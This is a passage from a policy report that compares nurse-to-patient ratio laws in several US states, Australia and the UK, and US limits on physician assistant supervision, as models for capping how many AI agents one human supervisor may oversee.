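The longer period could plausibly explain the difference, but Raja also studied different outcomes from the earlier researchers. The result also covers only one diagnosis, which is limited evidence about hospital care as a whole. For all patients on general wards, Raja found no significant change in length of stay. Spetz and colleagues offer a little support from a comparison of hospital types. Stays shortened in for-profit hospitals, which had been below average in staffing, but lengthened in public ones.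 The California law clearly increased nursing time, but the evidence that it made patients better off is much weaker. Queensland's later law provides a stronger test.

### Breaks and other compliance problems

Spetz and colleagues interviewed 23 managers at 12 California hospitals about how they met the limits. Most managers said meal breaks were a problem. To cover them, some hospitals created float pools of nurses who move between wards, others used charge nurses or agency staff, and one created a short shift just for meal cover. Managers thought nurses resented losing the freedom to take a break when their patients were settled. A few worried that each handover interrupted a patient's care.

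The managers overwhelmingly wanted more flexibility, especially the removal of "at all times". They also wanted limits that reflected how sick patients were. They thought the fixed number required too many nurses at night and for patients waiting to go home, and too few for patients with several serious illnesses. Hospitals are already supposed to add nurses for sicker patients, so the complaint about too few nurses suggests that the classification system still had little effect.

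Vocational nurses were less useful than the rule implies because they can't legally assess patients or give intravenous drugs, so hospitals had to pair them with registered nurses. Some registered nurses told their managers that this increased their workload, because they had to care for their own patients, do part of the work for the vocational nurse's patients, and supervise the vocational nurse. Each nurse was assigned five patients, but the registered nurse was partly responsible for all ten. A cap on agents per supervisor could fail in the same way if it counted a junior reviewer as a full supervisor even though they had to pass every difficult case to someone else.

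Several hospitals cut support staff at the same time, which left nurses with tasks such as bathing patients. At some hospitals, the limit protected patients who already had a nurse but made emergency patients wait longer, because no nurse on the inpatient wards could legally take them. In rare cases, ambulances had to go to other hospitals.

### Enforcement

California had no specific fine for breaking the limits until 2020. Before then, the state could cite a hospital, and could fine it if the shortage put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Even so, Raja found that only seven of the 212 hospitals were below the required staffing on average in 2006, and suggests that hospitals complied because they feared bad publicity. Seven is the minimum number that broke the limits, since a hospital can comply on average and still break them during lunch breaks. The count also leaves out small rural hospitals,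 many of which had waivers.

Published counts of violations conflict. One source that Raja cites reports 634 violations of the ratios between 2008 and 2017. Another reports 235 deficiencies between January 2007 and October 2012, of which only five concerned staffing. Violations are hard to count partly because hospitals had no specific duty to tell the state when they exceeded the limit, according to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022), although they had to report a sudden staffing emergency. Nurses' unions encouraged their members to report violations, so the totals probably depend as much on who complained as on how often hospitals broke the rule.

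### Massachusetts: a limit that changed little

Massachusetts passed a narrower law in 2014 that covers only intensive care and limits each nurse to one or two patients. The limit depends on how stable the patient is, based on the judgment of the unit's nurses and the score from an acuity tool, which measures how much care a patient needs. Teaching hospitals had to comply by March 31, 2016, and other hospitals by January 31, 2017.

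*Patient Outcomes After the Introduction of Statewide ICU Nurse Staffing Regulations* (Law, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) compared about 60,000 intensive-care admissions at six Massachusetts teaching hospitals with more than a million at 114 teaching hospitals in other states. The study left out the year before the deadline, when hospitals might already have been adjusting, and compared the years on either side of it. Deaths, measured against the number expected from patients' illnesses, fell by similar amounts in both groups. The odds ratio for the law's effect was 1.01 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.06). Complications such as bloodstream infections and injuries from falls did not change, but they affected under 1% of patients, too few to be a good measure of nursing. Results were similar for community hospitals and for patients on ventilators.

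However, staffing had barely changed. Massachusetts units went from 1.38 patients per nurse to 1.28, roughly one more nurse per shift in a 20-bed unit. Units in other states went from 1.35 to 1.31 without such a law, and the two changes were not statistically different. The data covered only three Massachusetts hospitals and 33 elsewhere, so a modest effect on staffing could have gone unnoticed. But the Massachusetts hospitals already averaged well under two patients per nurse before the law took effect. The law could therefore require more nurses only at busy moments or when the acuity tool called for one nurse per patient, and hospitals had considerable freedom in choosing their tool.

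The study therefore provides little evidence about whether more nurses save lives in intensive care. Taken at face value, the gap between Massachusetts and the other states is about 0.06 of a patient per nurse. At the Pennsylvania rate, that would change the odds of death by less than half of one percent, far too little for the study to detect. The study provides much better evidence about how to design a limit. A legal maximum set above what most institutions already do will probably change little, however sound the reasons for having one. The same would be true of a cap of 20 agents per supervisor in an industry where most people supervise ten.

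Opponents of ratios have applied the Massachusetts result more broadly. In a letter against a Minnesota staffing bill, Park Nicollet Methodist Hospital (2023) argued that mandated ratios would raise costs with no promise of better care, and enclosed both the Massachusetts study and the 2009 California report. The California report gives this argument some support, but the Massachusetts study gives it little because the law it examined hardly changed the number of nurses.

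### California's psychiatric hospitals

Assembly Bill 394 also required California's health department to set limits for psychiatric hospitals, but for more than two decades the department set none for freestanding, privately run ones. Working Nurse explains that these hospitals could base staffing on their own assessment of patients' needs, while psychiatric units in general hospitals had a fixed limit. The state acted after a February 2025 *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation described abuse and understaffing, according to *California psychiatric staffing law takes effect* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

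The new limits took effect as emergency regulations on June 1, 2026. Each licensed nurse may have at most six adult patients or five patients under 18. Up to half of the nurses counted may be vocational nurses or psychiatric technicians, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Announcement of Updated Acute Psychiatric Hospital Regulations* (2026), though Watkins and Stone's *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* (2026) describes the limits as applying to registered nurses. Under the department's rule, a ward with 24 adults needs four licensed nurses, only two of whom must be registered nurses. Each registered nurse could then be responsible for assessing 12 patients.

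As in general hospitals, the limit applies at every moment, so hospitals may not average it over a shift or any other period. Nurse administrators with duties away from patients don't count toward the required staffing. The department rejected a proposal for lower staffing at night.

Under Senate Bill 596, which took effect on January 31, 2026, every day out of compliance is now a separate violation. The fine is $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one. If the state treated each day after the first as a repeat violation, a week over the limit would cost a hospital with a clean record $195,000 instead of $15,000. For violations that put patients in immediate jeopardy, the maximum fine is $75,000 for the first, rising to $125,000 for the third. The law also prevents a hospital that is short of nurses from claiming that it exhausted its on-call list if the people it phoned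 were not scheduled to be on call or in a float pool.

Hospitals had warned that more than 800 beds would close if the limits took effect on the original date of January 31. The department gave hospitals four more months, and they hired more than 1,000 nurses. In the early days of the rule, 65 beds closed, less than a tenth of the forecast, and about half of them were for children and teenagers, according to *Making a bad situation worse* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Still, four counties lost an average of 15% of their acute psychiatric beds, and Contra Costa County lost 29%.

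By August just under 70 beds were closed, and Kirsten Barlow of the California Hospital Association knew of no hospital that had reopened a unit, according to *California's psych nurse ratio fallout prompts a new state inspection unit* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The association represents hospitals that want a looser rule, and nobody has yet published an independent estimate of the effects on patients. Closed beds are easier to count than the assaults and suicides that better staffing prevented, so early reports of this kind will tend to make any new limit look worse than it is.

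The hospitals want a limit of 12 patients per nurse overnight, permission to count mental health technicians and counselors who work under a registered nurse, and an end to the "at all times" requirement while other staff are with patients, for example in group therapy. Kristen Pace, a behavioral health executive at the hospital group John Muir Health, said that three extra nurses to cover breaks mean 18 fewer patients. That is true only if the hospital can't find three more nurses. If it could, it would pay their wages and wouldn't need to close any beds. It is reasonable to assume a hospital can't find them in many places, since about half of the affected hospitals are in counties with an official shortage of nurses. A cap on AI agents per supervisor would likewise reduce the work done only where companies could not, or would not, hire more supervisors.

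Some nurses are also unhappy. Barlow says an unusual number have resigned or taken leave, largely because hospitals have cut technician and counselor jobs and given nurses the work. General hospitals had the same problem with support staff after 2004, and the California Nurses Association wants protection against such layoffs while hospitals adjust to the rule.

The union regards the limits as a safety measure 27 years in the making, but it objected strongly to the first draft. National Nurses United, its parent organization, complained that the draft allowed a registered nurse to be responsible for up to 24 patients during a 12-hour shift and didn't clearly set a maximum at any one time. The department removed the 24-patient provision and added a clear maximum. It did not change which staff count toward the limits, and the union is still asking for limits that cover registered nurses alone,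 with no more than four young patients each.

Since June, the state has also moved compliance inspections of all the affected hospitals from regional offices to a new central unit staffed by reviewers with clinical backgrounds. Hospitals that can't meet the limits despite their best efforts may apply for an exemption called program flexibility, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Acute Psychiatric Hospitals Staffing Regulation Program Flexes* (2026). Twenty legislators from both parties have signed a letter asking the department to revise the rule so that closed beds can reopen.

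The California Department of Public Health invited comments on a separate night limit at a July 23 meeting, which it announced in *AFL 26-25* (2026). The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives the department until July 31, 2027 to adopt permanent regulations.

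## Nurse staffing laws in Victoria, Queensland, Wales and Scotland

California limits how many patients each nurse may have at any moment and forbids averaging. Four laws in Australia and the United Kingdom give hospitals more freedom. Victoria and Queensland fix a number for the ward but let its nurses divide the patients unevenly. Wales and Scotland require hospitals to use a set method to work out how many nurses they need, without fixing a general number.

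| Law | What the hospital must do | Who decides the number |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2015 | Staff each ward to a minimum on every shift | The state |
| Queensland, 2016 | Keep each ward's average within a limit | The state |
| Wales, 2016 | Calculate each ward's staffing and take all reasonable steps to maintain it | A senior nurse whom the health board designates |
| Scotland, 2019 | Provide appropriate staffing and review it by a set method | The health board |

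### Victoria: a number for each ward and shift

Victoria's ratios began in 2000 as part of a collective labor agreement for public hospitals. Parliament moved them into law in 2015 with the Safe Patient Care Act, which does not cover private hospitals. The Act sorts public hospitals into four levels, with the largest and busiest in level 1. The nurses' union lists the limits for general medical and surgical wards in ANMF (Vic Branch)'s *Improved ratios for 26 public hospitals FAQs*:

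| Hospital level | Patients per nurse, morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

A nurse in charge comes on top of these numbers, except at night in level 4 hospitals.

In Victoria, the limit determines how many nurses a ward needs, and the nurse in charge decides who looks after whom. The Victorian Department of Health and Human Services' *Guide to implementation of amendments to the Safe Patient Care* (2020) gives the example of a ward with 28 patients and a limit of four, which needs seven nurses. Three nurses could share the nine sickest patients, one could take four, and the other three could take five each. This arrangement complies with Victoria's rule and gives the sickest patients more attention than an equal split would. Under California's rule, the three nurses with five patients each would be over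 a limit of four.

Patient numbers rarely divide evenly, so the number of nurses a ward needs often depends on how the hospital must round. On an afternoon shift in a level 3 hospital, the limit is six patients per nurse, so five nurses can cover 30 patients in a ward of 32. Under the old rule, the hospital could leave out the sixth nurse if the remaining patients needed no more than half a nurse's time and patients would still be safe. The two remaining patients count as a third of a nurse, so the ward could run with five nurses, who averaged 6.4 patients each. Hospitals must now always round up, so the same ward needs six nurses, who average 5.3 patients each. The old rule let hospitals routinely exceed the stated limit, and Victoria did not finish phasing it out until July 2023.

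When a ward combines two kinds of care, the hospital adds the number of nurses each part needs before rounding. Suppose a ward has 17 general beds with a limit of five patients per nurse and 13 palliative beds with a limit of four. The general beds need 3.40 nurses and the palliative beds 3.25, for a total of 6.65, which the hospital rounds up to seven. Rounding each part separately would give eight. The hospital may use the combined figure only if it publishes the ward's makeup every six months. Otherwise the stricter limit applies to the whole ward, which then needs eight nurses, so hospitals have a reason to disclose how they use their beds.

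### Victoria's recent amendments

Victorian amendments passed in 2025 require one nurse for every occupied intensive-care bed in level 1 and level 2 hospitals, although a nurse may take two patients who are not critically ill. The largest units also need a team leader for every ten beds and, by day, a liaison nurse for every 15. According to the Victorian Department of Health's *Guide to implementation of the Safe Patient Care* (2025), a unit with 32 beds needs four team leaders and three liaison nurses. Adding 32 bedside nurses and a nurse in charge brings the total to 40 on a morning shift if every bed is full.

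The team leader requirement is the closest these nursing laws come to a supervision ratio, since ten full beds usually mean ten nurses. But the Act does not define the team leader's role. The department planned to describe it in separate guidance and leaves hospitals to adapt it to their own needs. A hospital could therefore fill the posts without supporting its bedside nurses much more closely.

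Hospitals had to meet a quarter of the new requirements at first, three quarters from December 2025 and all of them from July 2026. During the first two stages, nobody could take an alleged breach to the Act's local dispute process. The department did not expect hospitals to use agency staff or overtime to comply then, but it required them to keep rosters and payroll data and to explain any shortfall. California's psychiatric hospitals, by contrast, had a four-month delay and then had to meet the full limit at once.

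In 2026, Victoria also moved 26 hospitals into higher categories with stricter limits. Wonthaggi Hospital, for example, goes from level 4 to level 2. A ward there with 24 patients will need six nurses in the morning and five in the afternoon, up from four on each shift, and will still need three at night. The government has promised A$109.7 million and more than 250 full-time posts, and Parliament has passed the bill, according to Lily D'Ambrosio's *Stronger Nurse To Patient Ratios For Better Care*. The changes will reach general wards in July 2027, emergency departments in 2028 and intensive care in 2029, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Nursing and midwifery* page.

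Before this review, the state had seldom changed a hospital's level. It put three hospitals, including Sunshine Hospital, in level 1 in 2019 and moved Warrnambool's hospital up to level 2 in 2022. Other hospitals kept the same limits for years even as they grew busier. The new categories depend on published figures such as bed days and emergency visits, which should make them easier to update. But the union has also secured a promise that no hospital will move down, so at least in this round, a hospital that has become less busy will keep its level.

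It is less certain that hospitals can find the nurses. The opposition did not vote against the bill, but in *Safe Patient Care (Nurse to Patient and Midwife to Patient Ratios)*, a speech to the state's upper house, Bath questioned whether hospitals short of staff and money could comply. The union argues that more than 6,000 nurses and midwives returned to work in the first few years of ratios because conditions had improved. But the union negotiated those ratios itself, and its figure doesn't show how many would have returned without them.

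### Queensland: a ward average, and the best test of a limit

Queensland's limits took effect on July 1, 2016, in 27 public hospitals. On general wards for adults, nurses may average at most four patients each on morning and afternoon shifts and seven at night. A ward with 24 patients therefore needs at least six nurses during the day, and one of them may have six patients if others have fewer. Queensland hospitals already used a workload planning tool, and the limits set a minimum number of nurses whatever the tool recommends.

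Before the law, nurses on these wards in 68 Queensland public hospitals averaged 5.5 patients, and each additional patient per nurse was associated with 12% higher odds of death within 30 days (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2020, *Case for hospital nurse-to-patient ratio legislation in Queensland, Australia, hospitals*).

The same team then tested the law in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021), comparing the 27 hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but had no limit. They used records of 231,902 patients from the year before the law and 257,253 from 2018, and took staffing levels from 17,010 nurse survey responses. The table gives the odds of each outcome in 2018 relative to the odds before the law, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

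| Outcome | Hospitals with the limit | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 1.07 (0.97 to 1.17) |
| Readmission within 7 days | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) | 1.06 (1.01 to 1.12) |

Dividing 0.89 by 1.07 gives 0.83, so the odds of death in the hospitals with the limit were about 17% lower than if they had changed as they did in the other hospitals. A rough confidence interval, which treats the two groups as independent, runs from 0.74 to 0.93, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The same calculation for readmissions gives 0.94, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.01, so that difference could be due to chance. Patients' stays became shorter in both groups, but by about 5% more where the limit applied.

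McHugh and colleagues also looked at hospitals whose staffing improved. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.86 to 0.99), 7% lower odds of readmission and 3% shorter stays. The result for deaths is almost identical to Pennsylvania's, even though this study followed changes over time and the Pennsylvania study compared hospitals at a single point in time.

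The researchers estimated that the savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the additional nurses. Their presentation of the results, *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), puts the benefit at 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 hospital days avoided. That is about one death avoided per 1,100 patients and a little over four hours off the average stay, based on the 160,167 patients in those hospitals in 2018. Patsy Yates, one of the researchers, urged governments to "consider if they can afford not to" adopt such limits, according to India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*. But most of the savings are hospital days, and a public hospital usually gives a freed bed to the next patient. The state then gets more treatment for its money, but its hospital budget doesn't shrink.

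### How far the Queensland result holds

The state chose which hospitals the limit would cover rather than assigning them at random. The covered hospitals were larger, with about 5,300 patients each in the first year against 3,200 in the comparison hospitals. Lasting differences like this cancel out because the study compares changes over time, but it has only two points in time, so it can't show whether deaths in the two groups were moving in parallel before 2016. More than a third of the gap between the groups also comes from a rise in deaths at the comparison hospitals. That rise was not statistically significant on its own, and nobody has shown that it would have happened in the 27 covered hospitals without the limit.

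The staffing data are weaker than the data on deaths. Only 32% of nurses answered the first survey and 27% the second, and 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough responses for a reliable measure. Thirty of those 36 averaged more than 4.5 patients per nurse before the law, and 21 still did two years later. Most of the improvement was in hospitals where the limit applied.

The 36 include comparison hospitals, which had no limit to obey, so the 21 cannot be read as a count of hospitals that broke the law. Night shifts also complicate the measure, because Queensland's limits allow more patients per nurse at night. A 28-patient ward staffed exactly to those limits would have seven nurses in the morning, seven in the afternoon and four at night, an average of 4.7 patients per nurse around the clock. Only a daytime average above 4.5 would suggest a breach. Still, the figures show that staffing changed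 at some hospitals and not at many others.

That makes the size of the fall in deaths puzzling. If one fewer patient per nurse lowers the odds of death by 7%, the full 17% difference would require about two and a half fewer patients per nurse. A change that large is hard to believe when most of the measured hospitals stayed above 4.5 patients per nurse. The margins of error are wide enough for staffing to explain the whole difference, but something else probably contributed, such as other improvements in the larger hospitals or bad years in the smaller ones.

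Queensland Health, which introduced the limits, helped to pay for the research, although the researchers took sole responsibility for their findings. The data on deaths come from official records, which leaves little room for biased reporting. Even with these weaknesses, the research is better evidence that a legal limit can save lives than anything from California or Massachusetts. It is fairly certain that the limit reduced deaths, but the 17% figure probably overstates its effect on its own.

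### Wales: a named nurse calculates

The Nurse Staffing Levels (Wales) Act 2016 requires the health boards that run Welsh hospitals to consider, wherever they provide care, whether they have enough nurses to look after patients sensitively. A stricter duty has applied to adult acute medical and surgical wards since April 2018, and ministers extended it to children's wards in October 2021. For each of these wards, the board must designate a person, usually its director of nursing, to calculate how many nurses the ward needs.

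The calculation combines three kinds of evidence. Nurses score how much care each patient needs, and a planning tool converts the scores into a recommended staffing level. The designated person then examines harms that tend to increase when nurses are overworked, chiefly falls, pressure ulcers and medication errors. Finally, they apply professional judgment to matters the tool can't capture, such as the ward's layout or the experience of its staff. Official guidance adds 26.9% to cover holidays, sickness and training, so the board must employ about 25 full-time nurses to fill a roster that needs the equivalent of 20.

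The designated person repeats the calculation at least every six months, and sooner if the ward's use changes. The board must tell patients what the level is and take all reasonable steps to maintain it. If the board has taken those steps, a Welsh ward that is one nurse short still complies, whereas the same shortage in Victoria would breach the ratio.

The Act contains no fine. Every three years, each board must report to ministers on how far it maintained the calculated levels, what harm followed when it did not, and what it did in response. The current reporting period runs until April 2027. The report is demanding because a board must connect its own staff shortages with injuries to its patients, but it comes too late to help the patients who were on the ward.

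### Scotland: a method for planning and a duty for the day

The *Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019* came into force in April 2024. It requires health boards to have suitably qualified staff in appropriate numbers at all times, and it covers other clinical professions as well as nurses. For certain services, most of them in nursing and midwifery, boards must also apply the "common staffing method" at least once a year. In outline, a board has to:

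1. Run a staffing tool designed for that type of service, along with a second tool that records how many staff the professionals there think they need.
2. Weigh the results against current staffing and vacancies, staff skills, measures of quality, local conditions, clinical advice, and comments from patients and employees.
3. Identify risks and take all reasonable steps to reduce them.
4. Decide what changes, if any, to make to its staffing or its services.

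A board can therefore follow every step and lawfully decide to change nothing. The tools inform the decision but do not bind it.

The Act has a separate procedure for day-to-day staff shortages. Boards must assess staffing in real time, and any member of staff can report a risk to the clinician in charge. If that person can't resolve it, the report goes to more senior managers and can reach the board. Staff who disagree with the outcome can have their disagreement recorded and ask for a review. Scottish nurses have no numerical limit to cite, but the procedure creates a written record of who knew about a shortage and what they decided.

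Each year, boards must report to ministers on their compliance, their use of expensive agency staff, and any severe and recurrent risks, according to a paper by NHS Ayrshire & Arran (2026), one of the boards. The national body Healthcare Improvement Scotland also monitors the boards. As in Wales, boards with a shortage face scrutiny but no set fine.

### Whether the Scottish duties changed staffing

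The Scottish Government published the first national results in its *Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019 2024/25 Ministerial Annual Report*. Most boards reported "reasonable" or "substantial" assurance that they were complying. These are auditors' terms, and "reasonable" means a generally sound system with some gaps. The report also describes boards using the staffing method in their workforce plans and strengthening their internal reporting.

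These findings don't measure how many nurses were on the wards. A board can be confident that it ran the tools and consulted its staff even if its wards are as short of nurses as before. The boards also assessed their own compliance. In an April 2026 paper, NHS Ayrshire & Arran noted that its own "reasonable assurance" matched that of most other boards. It saw no immediate policy implications in the ministers' report, a mild conclusion after a year in which most boards had found some gaps in their own compliance.

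When reporting on the Act's guiding principles, boards must explain how their steps "have improved outcomes for service users". Because this wording presumes improvement, a board that had complied fully and found no benefit would struggle to report that candidly.

Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Healthcare Staffing Programme* (2026) has since reviewed how effective the common staffing method is and how boards apply it, as the Act requires, and made recommendations to ministers. Regular review is a strength of the Scottish design. But finding out whether the Act put more staff on wards would require comparing staffing before and after 2024 with staffing somewhere the Act doesn't apply, as McHugh and colleagues did for Queensland. That will be difficult, because the duties began in every Scottish board at the same time.

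### What a number does better, and what a calculation does better

A fixed number is easy to check. A nurse in Victoria can tell during a shift whether the ward complies by counting patients and colleagues. A fixed number also makes it easier to estimate the cost of complying. Once Victoria had reclassified 26 hospitals, the government could work out how many posts the change required and had to say how it would pay for them. The Welsh calculation also yields a number, and once a board has told patients what it is, they can compare it with the nurses they see. Unlike in Victoria, though, the board can defend a shortfall by pointing to its efforts.

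Calculated staffing levels adapt to change better than fixed ratios. Wales recalculates twice a year, while most Victorian hospitals kept the same level for as long as the ratios existed. A calculation can also account for how ill patients are and how experienced staff are, which the English ward studies suggest matters as much as headcount. Its main weakness is that the organization doing the calculation also pays the wages. California's earlier staffing plans had this problem and did little to constrain hospitals. Wales reduces the problem by naming one accountable nurse and prescribing the evidence that nurse must use, though the nurse still works for the board.

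The two approaches can work together, as they do in Queensland, where the planning tool can require more staff than the legal minimum but not fewer. For AI agents, a duty to calculate a limit would be easier to introduce first, since no one has good grounds for choosing a particular number. Companies also have better data for this than hospitals do, because their systems can log how many actions each supervisor approved, how long each approval took and how many errors were found later. A regulator could require a named person to set the limit from those records and publish it. It could add a fixed maximum once the records showed where supervision tends to fail.

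## How many physician assistants and nurse practitioners one physician may supervise

State limits on how many physician assistants (PAs) one physician may supervise are a closer model for a cap on AI agents per supervisor than nurse staffing laws are, because the physician is responsible for care that other people give. Some states also set limits for nurse practitioners, registered nurses with advanced training in diagnosing and prescribing.

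### What the supervising physician must do

In California, a PA may make any clinical decision a physician can, within the terms of a written practice agreement between the two. The agreement must cover which services the PA may perform, which drugs the PA may order, how the two will communicate and consult, and how the physician will keep evaluating the PA's competence. The physician accepts responsibility for the PA's work but does not have to be in the building. According to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Background Paper for The Physician Assistant Board of California* (2025), the physician must be reachable by phone or other electronic means while the PA examines a patient.

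In *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) also expects supervising physicians to review the PA's work and records continually and to name a substitute in the same specialty for when they are unavailable.

In 2018, 20 states required physicians to co-sign a set number or percentage of a PA's charts, according to the American Medical Association's survey of state laws, *Physician assistant scope of practice* (2018). California required physicians to review a sample of at least ten charts a month for at least ten months of the year. Hawaii required the physician to review the records of every patient the PA saw, within seven working days. By June 2021, 35 states and the District of Columbia let each practice set its own co-signature rules, according to KFF's *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (2021). Those states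 included California but not Hawaii.

These quotas affected the physician's workload more than the cap did. Suppose each PA sees 20 patients a day and the physician needs three minutes to review a record. The reviews would take two hours a day in Hawaii, which then allowed two PAs per physician, but only two hours a month in California, which allowed four.

### What states count

A limit of four can mean four people working at once, four full-time jobs or four signed agreements. The table applies four of the rules in the AMA's 2018 survey to two hypothetical practices, each with one supervising physician. The first has eight half-time PAs, four in the morning and four in the afternoon. The second has twelve full-time PAs, with four on each of three shifts.

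| State and limit in 2018 | Eight half-time PAs | Twelve full-time PAs |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana: four PAs supervised at the same time, with no limit of four on agreements | Complies | Complies |
| Illinois: agreements with five full-time equivalents | Complies (counts as 4) | Breaks the limit (counts as 12) |
| Alabama: 160 hours of PA work a week | Complies (160 hours) | Breaks the limit (480 hours) |
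| Kentucky: four agreements, and four PAs supervised at one time | Breaks the limit | Breaks the limit |

Indiana's rule suits a supervisor who answers calls, since only the PAs on duty can call. It does little to limit the work of one who reads charts afterwards, because that supervisor has to read the charts from all three shifts. Alabama's rule comes closest to measuring how much work the physician has delegated. The state has since raised its limit to 360 hours a week, or nine full-time PAs, according to *Revisiting California’s Supervising Physician-to-Physician Assistant Ratio Requirement* (Kidd, 2024). An AI agent running nonstop would use 168 hours a week, so the same limit would allow only two.

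Even official descriptions of a limit can be inconsistent about what it counts. California's statute refers to PAs supervised "at any one time". The Senate committee's background paper uses similar words in one place, but in another describes the rule as a limit on how many PAs a physician may have practice agreements with. A clinic where one physician supervises different PAs on each of two shifts could comply under the first reading but not the second.

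Some states waive their limits for hospitals or for practices in medically underserved areas, as Kidd notes. The hospital exemption is easy to defend because other doctors are usually nearby. In an underserved area there may be no other doctor to ask, so an exemption there makes sense only if patients are better off with a thinly supervised PA than with no one.

Limits on nurse practitioners are less common. Most states set no number, according to *How Many NPs Can a Physician Supervise?* (Turitzin, 2026), and in many states nurse practitioners can practice without a supervising physician. Where limits exist, they may cover only part of the job. In 2014, California allowed a physician to supervise at most four nurse practitioners and nurse-midwives in supplying or ordering drugs, and the California Legislature (2014) considered a bill to raise the limit to six. That limit did not mention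 physician assistants, who had their own limit of four, so one physician could apparently supervise four from each group.

### How far the limits have moved

By April 2025, 22 states had no limit on PAs per physician and 27 had one, according to figures that California's Physician Assistant Board gave the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions (2025). The remaining state is probably Alabama, because it counts hours. The AMA had found only 12 states without a limit in 2018, and KFF found 15 in 2021. The lists disagree about some states. For example, the AMA and KFF both put Arkansas and Minnesota among the states without a limit, but Kidd's 2024 list includes neither. Even so, the number of states without a limit has clearly risen. The totals have probably changed again since April 2025, as the American Academy of Physician Associates (AAPA, 2026) counted more than 30 state legislative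 wins for PAs by late August 2026.

Other states kept a limit but raised it. Kidd lists 13 that did so between 2017 and 2024:

| Most PAs per physician in 2024 | States, with the earlier limit |
|---|---|
| 4 | Hawaii (2) |
| 5 | Kansas (3), Ohio (3) |
| 6 | Arizona (4), Missouri (3), Oklahoma (4), Pennsylvania (4), South Carolina (3) |
| 7 | Illinois (5) |
| 8 | Colorado (4), Louisiana (4) |
| 10 | Florida (4), Washington (5) |

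Washington has apparently dropped its limit since then. PAs take the same national examination wherever they work, so differences in training can't explain why Florida allows ten per physician and Hawaii allows four.

### California goes from four to eight

California had limited physicians to supervising four PAs since 2008. In March 2020 the state suspended both the limit and the requirement for a written agreement because of the pandemic. The California Medical Association told doctors they could supervise as many PAs and nurse practitioners as they could "competently and confidently supervise". The suspension lasted until the state of emergency ended in February 2023.

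Later that year, the legislature allowed a physician to supervise eight PAs if they only evaluated patients at home and did not treat them or prescribe drugs. These PAs check for problems such as conflicting medications, unsafe homes and a lack of food. According to the Medical Board of California (2023), one argument for the change was that supervising some of these tasks was unnecessary and that the related chart reviews burdened physicians. The exception based the number of PAs on how much harm they could do, which few of the other limits do. A cap on AI agents could likewise be higher for agents that only gather information than for agents that act on it.

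The general increase came through Assembly Bill 1501, a routine bill to extend the life of the Physician Assistant Board. In March 2025, the background paper for the legislature's review of the board included a question about the agreements and the limit: "does this scheme add any actual value to patient care?" The board replied that there was no clear evidence that the limit reduced costs, improved safety or led to better outcomes. In April, the Assembly committee declined to propose a change because interested groups had not reached a consensus.

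The Senate then amended the bill to allow eight PAs per physician in every setting, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). LegiScan's *Physician assistants and podiatrists* (2025) lists the final votes as 40 to 0 in the Senate and 76 to 1 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 1, 2025, and the new limit took effect on January 1, 2026. The law no longer treats home evaluations separately, so the same limit applies to PAs who perform them and PAs who prescribe opioids.

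Supporters argued mainly that the old limit kept patients from getting care. The background paper cites a state commission, which forecast that California would be short 4,103 full-time primary care clinicians by 2030 and estimated that PAs and nurse practitioners could provide up to 75% of primary care. It also quotes a 2018 report by the University of California, San Francisco, and a health foundation, which found that the limit could keep community health centers from expanding to meet demand. The argument is plausible, because the limit matters most where doctors are scarce. Under the old rule, a group of ten physicians could have had 40 PAs, while a rural clinic with one physician could have had four. The board's president, Vasco Deon Kidd, told a legislator who asked about the Central Valley, where care is hard to get, that changing the limit was among the most effective remedies (Physician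 Assistant Board, 2025). The state's association of PAs supported the bill and pointed out that many other states had abandoned limits.

No one formally objected to the bill, but some people with no stake in stopping it raised concerns. Assembly committee staff noted that any such change raises questions about the quality of care. After the bill passed, the law firm Hooper Lundy warned clients in *New California Law Increases Maximum Physician-to-PA Supervision Ratio* that physicians with more PAs may have less time for each, which could put patients at greater risk. Another firm, Hanson Bridgett, advised in *New California Law Will Allow Physicians to Supervise More Physician Assistants* that a limit of four might still suit some specialties until better safeguards were in place. Employers can still set a lower limit, and insurers may require one.

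### Who wants the limits, and who doesn't

The American Academy of Physician Associates (AAPA) opposes any legal limit on how many PAs a physician may work with. In *PA State Practice Environment* (2025), it argues that each practice should decide that number and how many charts the physician signs. It also wants states to stop requiring PAs to have a formal relationship with a particular physician.

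Several states no longer require physician assistants (PAs) to have an agreement with a physician. Maine dropped the requirement in April 2026, joining Iowa, Montana, New Hampshire, North Dakota, South Dakota, Utah and Wyoming, according to *More states make it easier for physician assistants to practice* (Hassanein, 2026). Virginia dropped it the same month for PAs with three years of full-time experience. A limit on how many agreements a physician may have does not affect PAs who don't need an agreement.

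The AMA opposes these laws. It holds that PAs should treat patients only under a physician's direction and supervision, and that physicians must keep ultimate responsibility for care. In *Scope of Practice 2025 State Legislative Activity* (2025), it counted at least 30 bills that year that would have weakened or removed supervision or collaboration requirements for PAs, 22 of which failed. But the policies cited in its 2018 survey defend supervision itself without specifying how many PAs a physician may supervise. A doctors' group can consistently fight to keep supervision without minding whether a physician supervises four PAs or eight, especially since many physicians employ PAs.

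The outcome affects the income of members of both organizations. AAPA's proposal also has the same weakness as California's early nurse staffing plans, because the business that saves money by hiring fewer physicians would decide how many it needs.

### No evidence for any particular number

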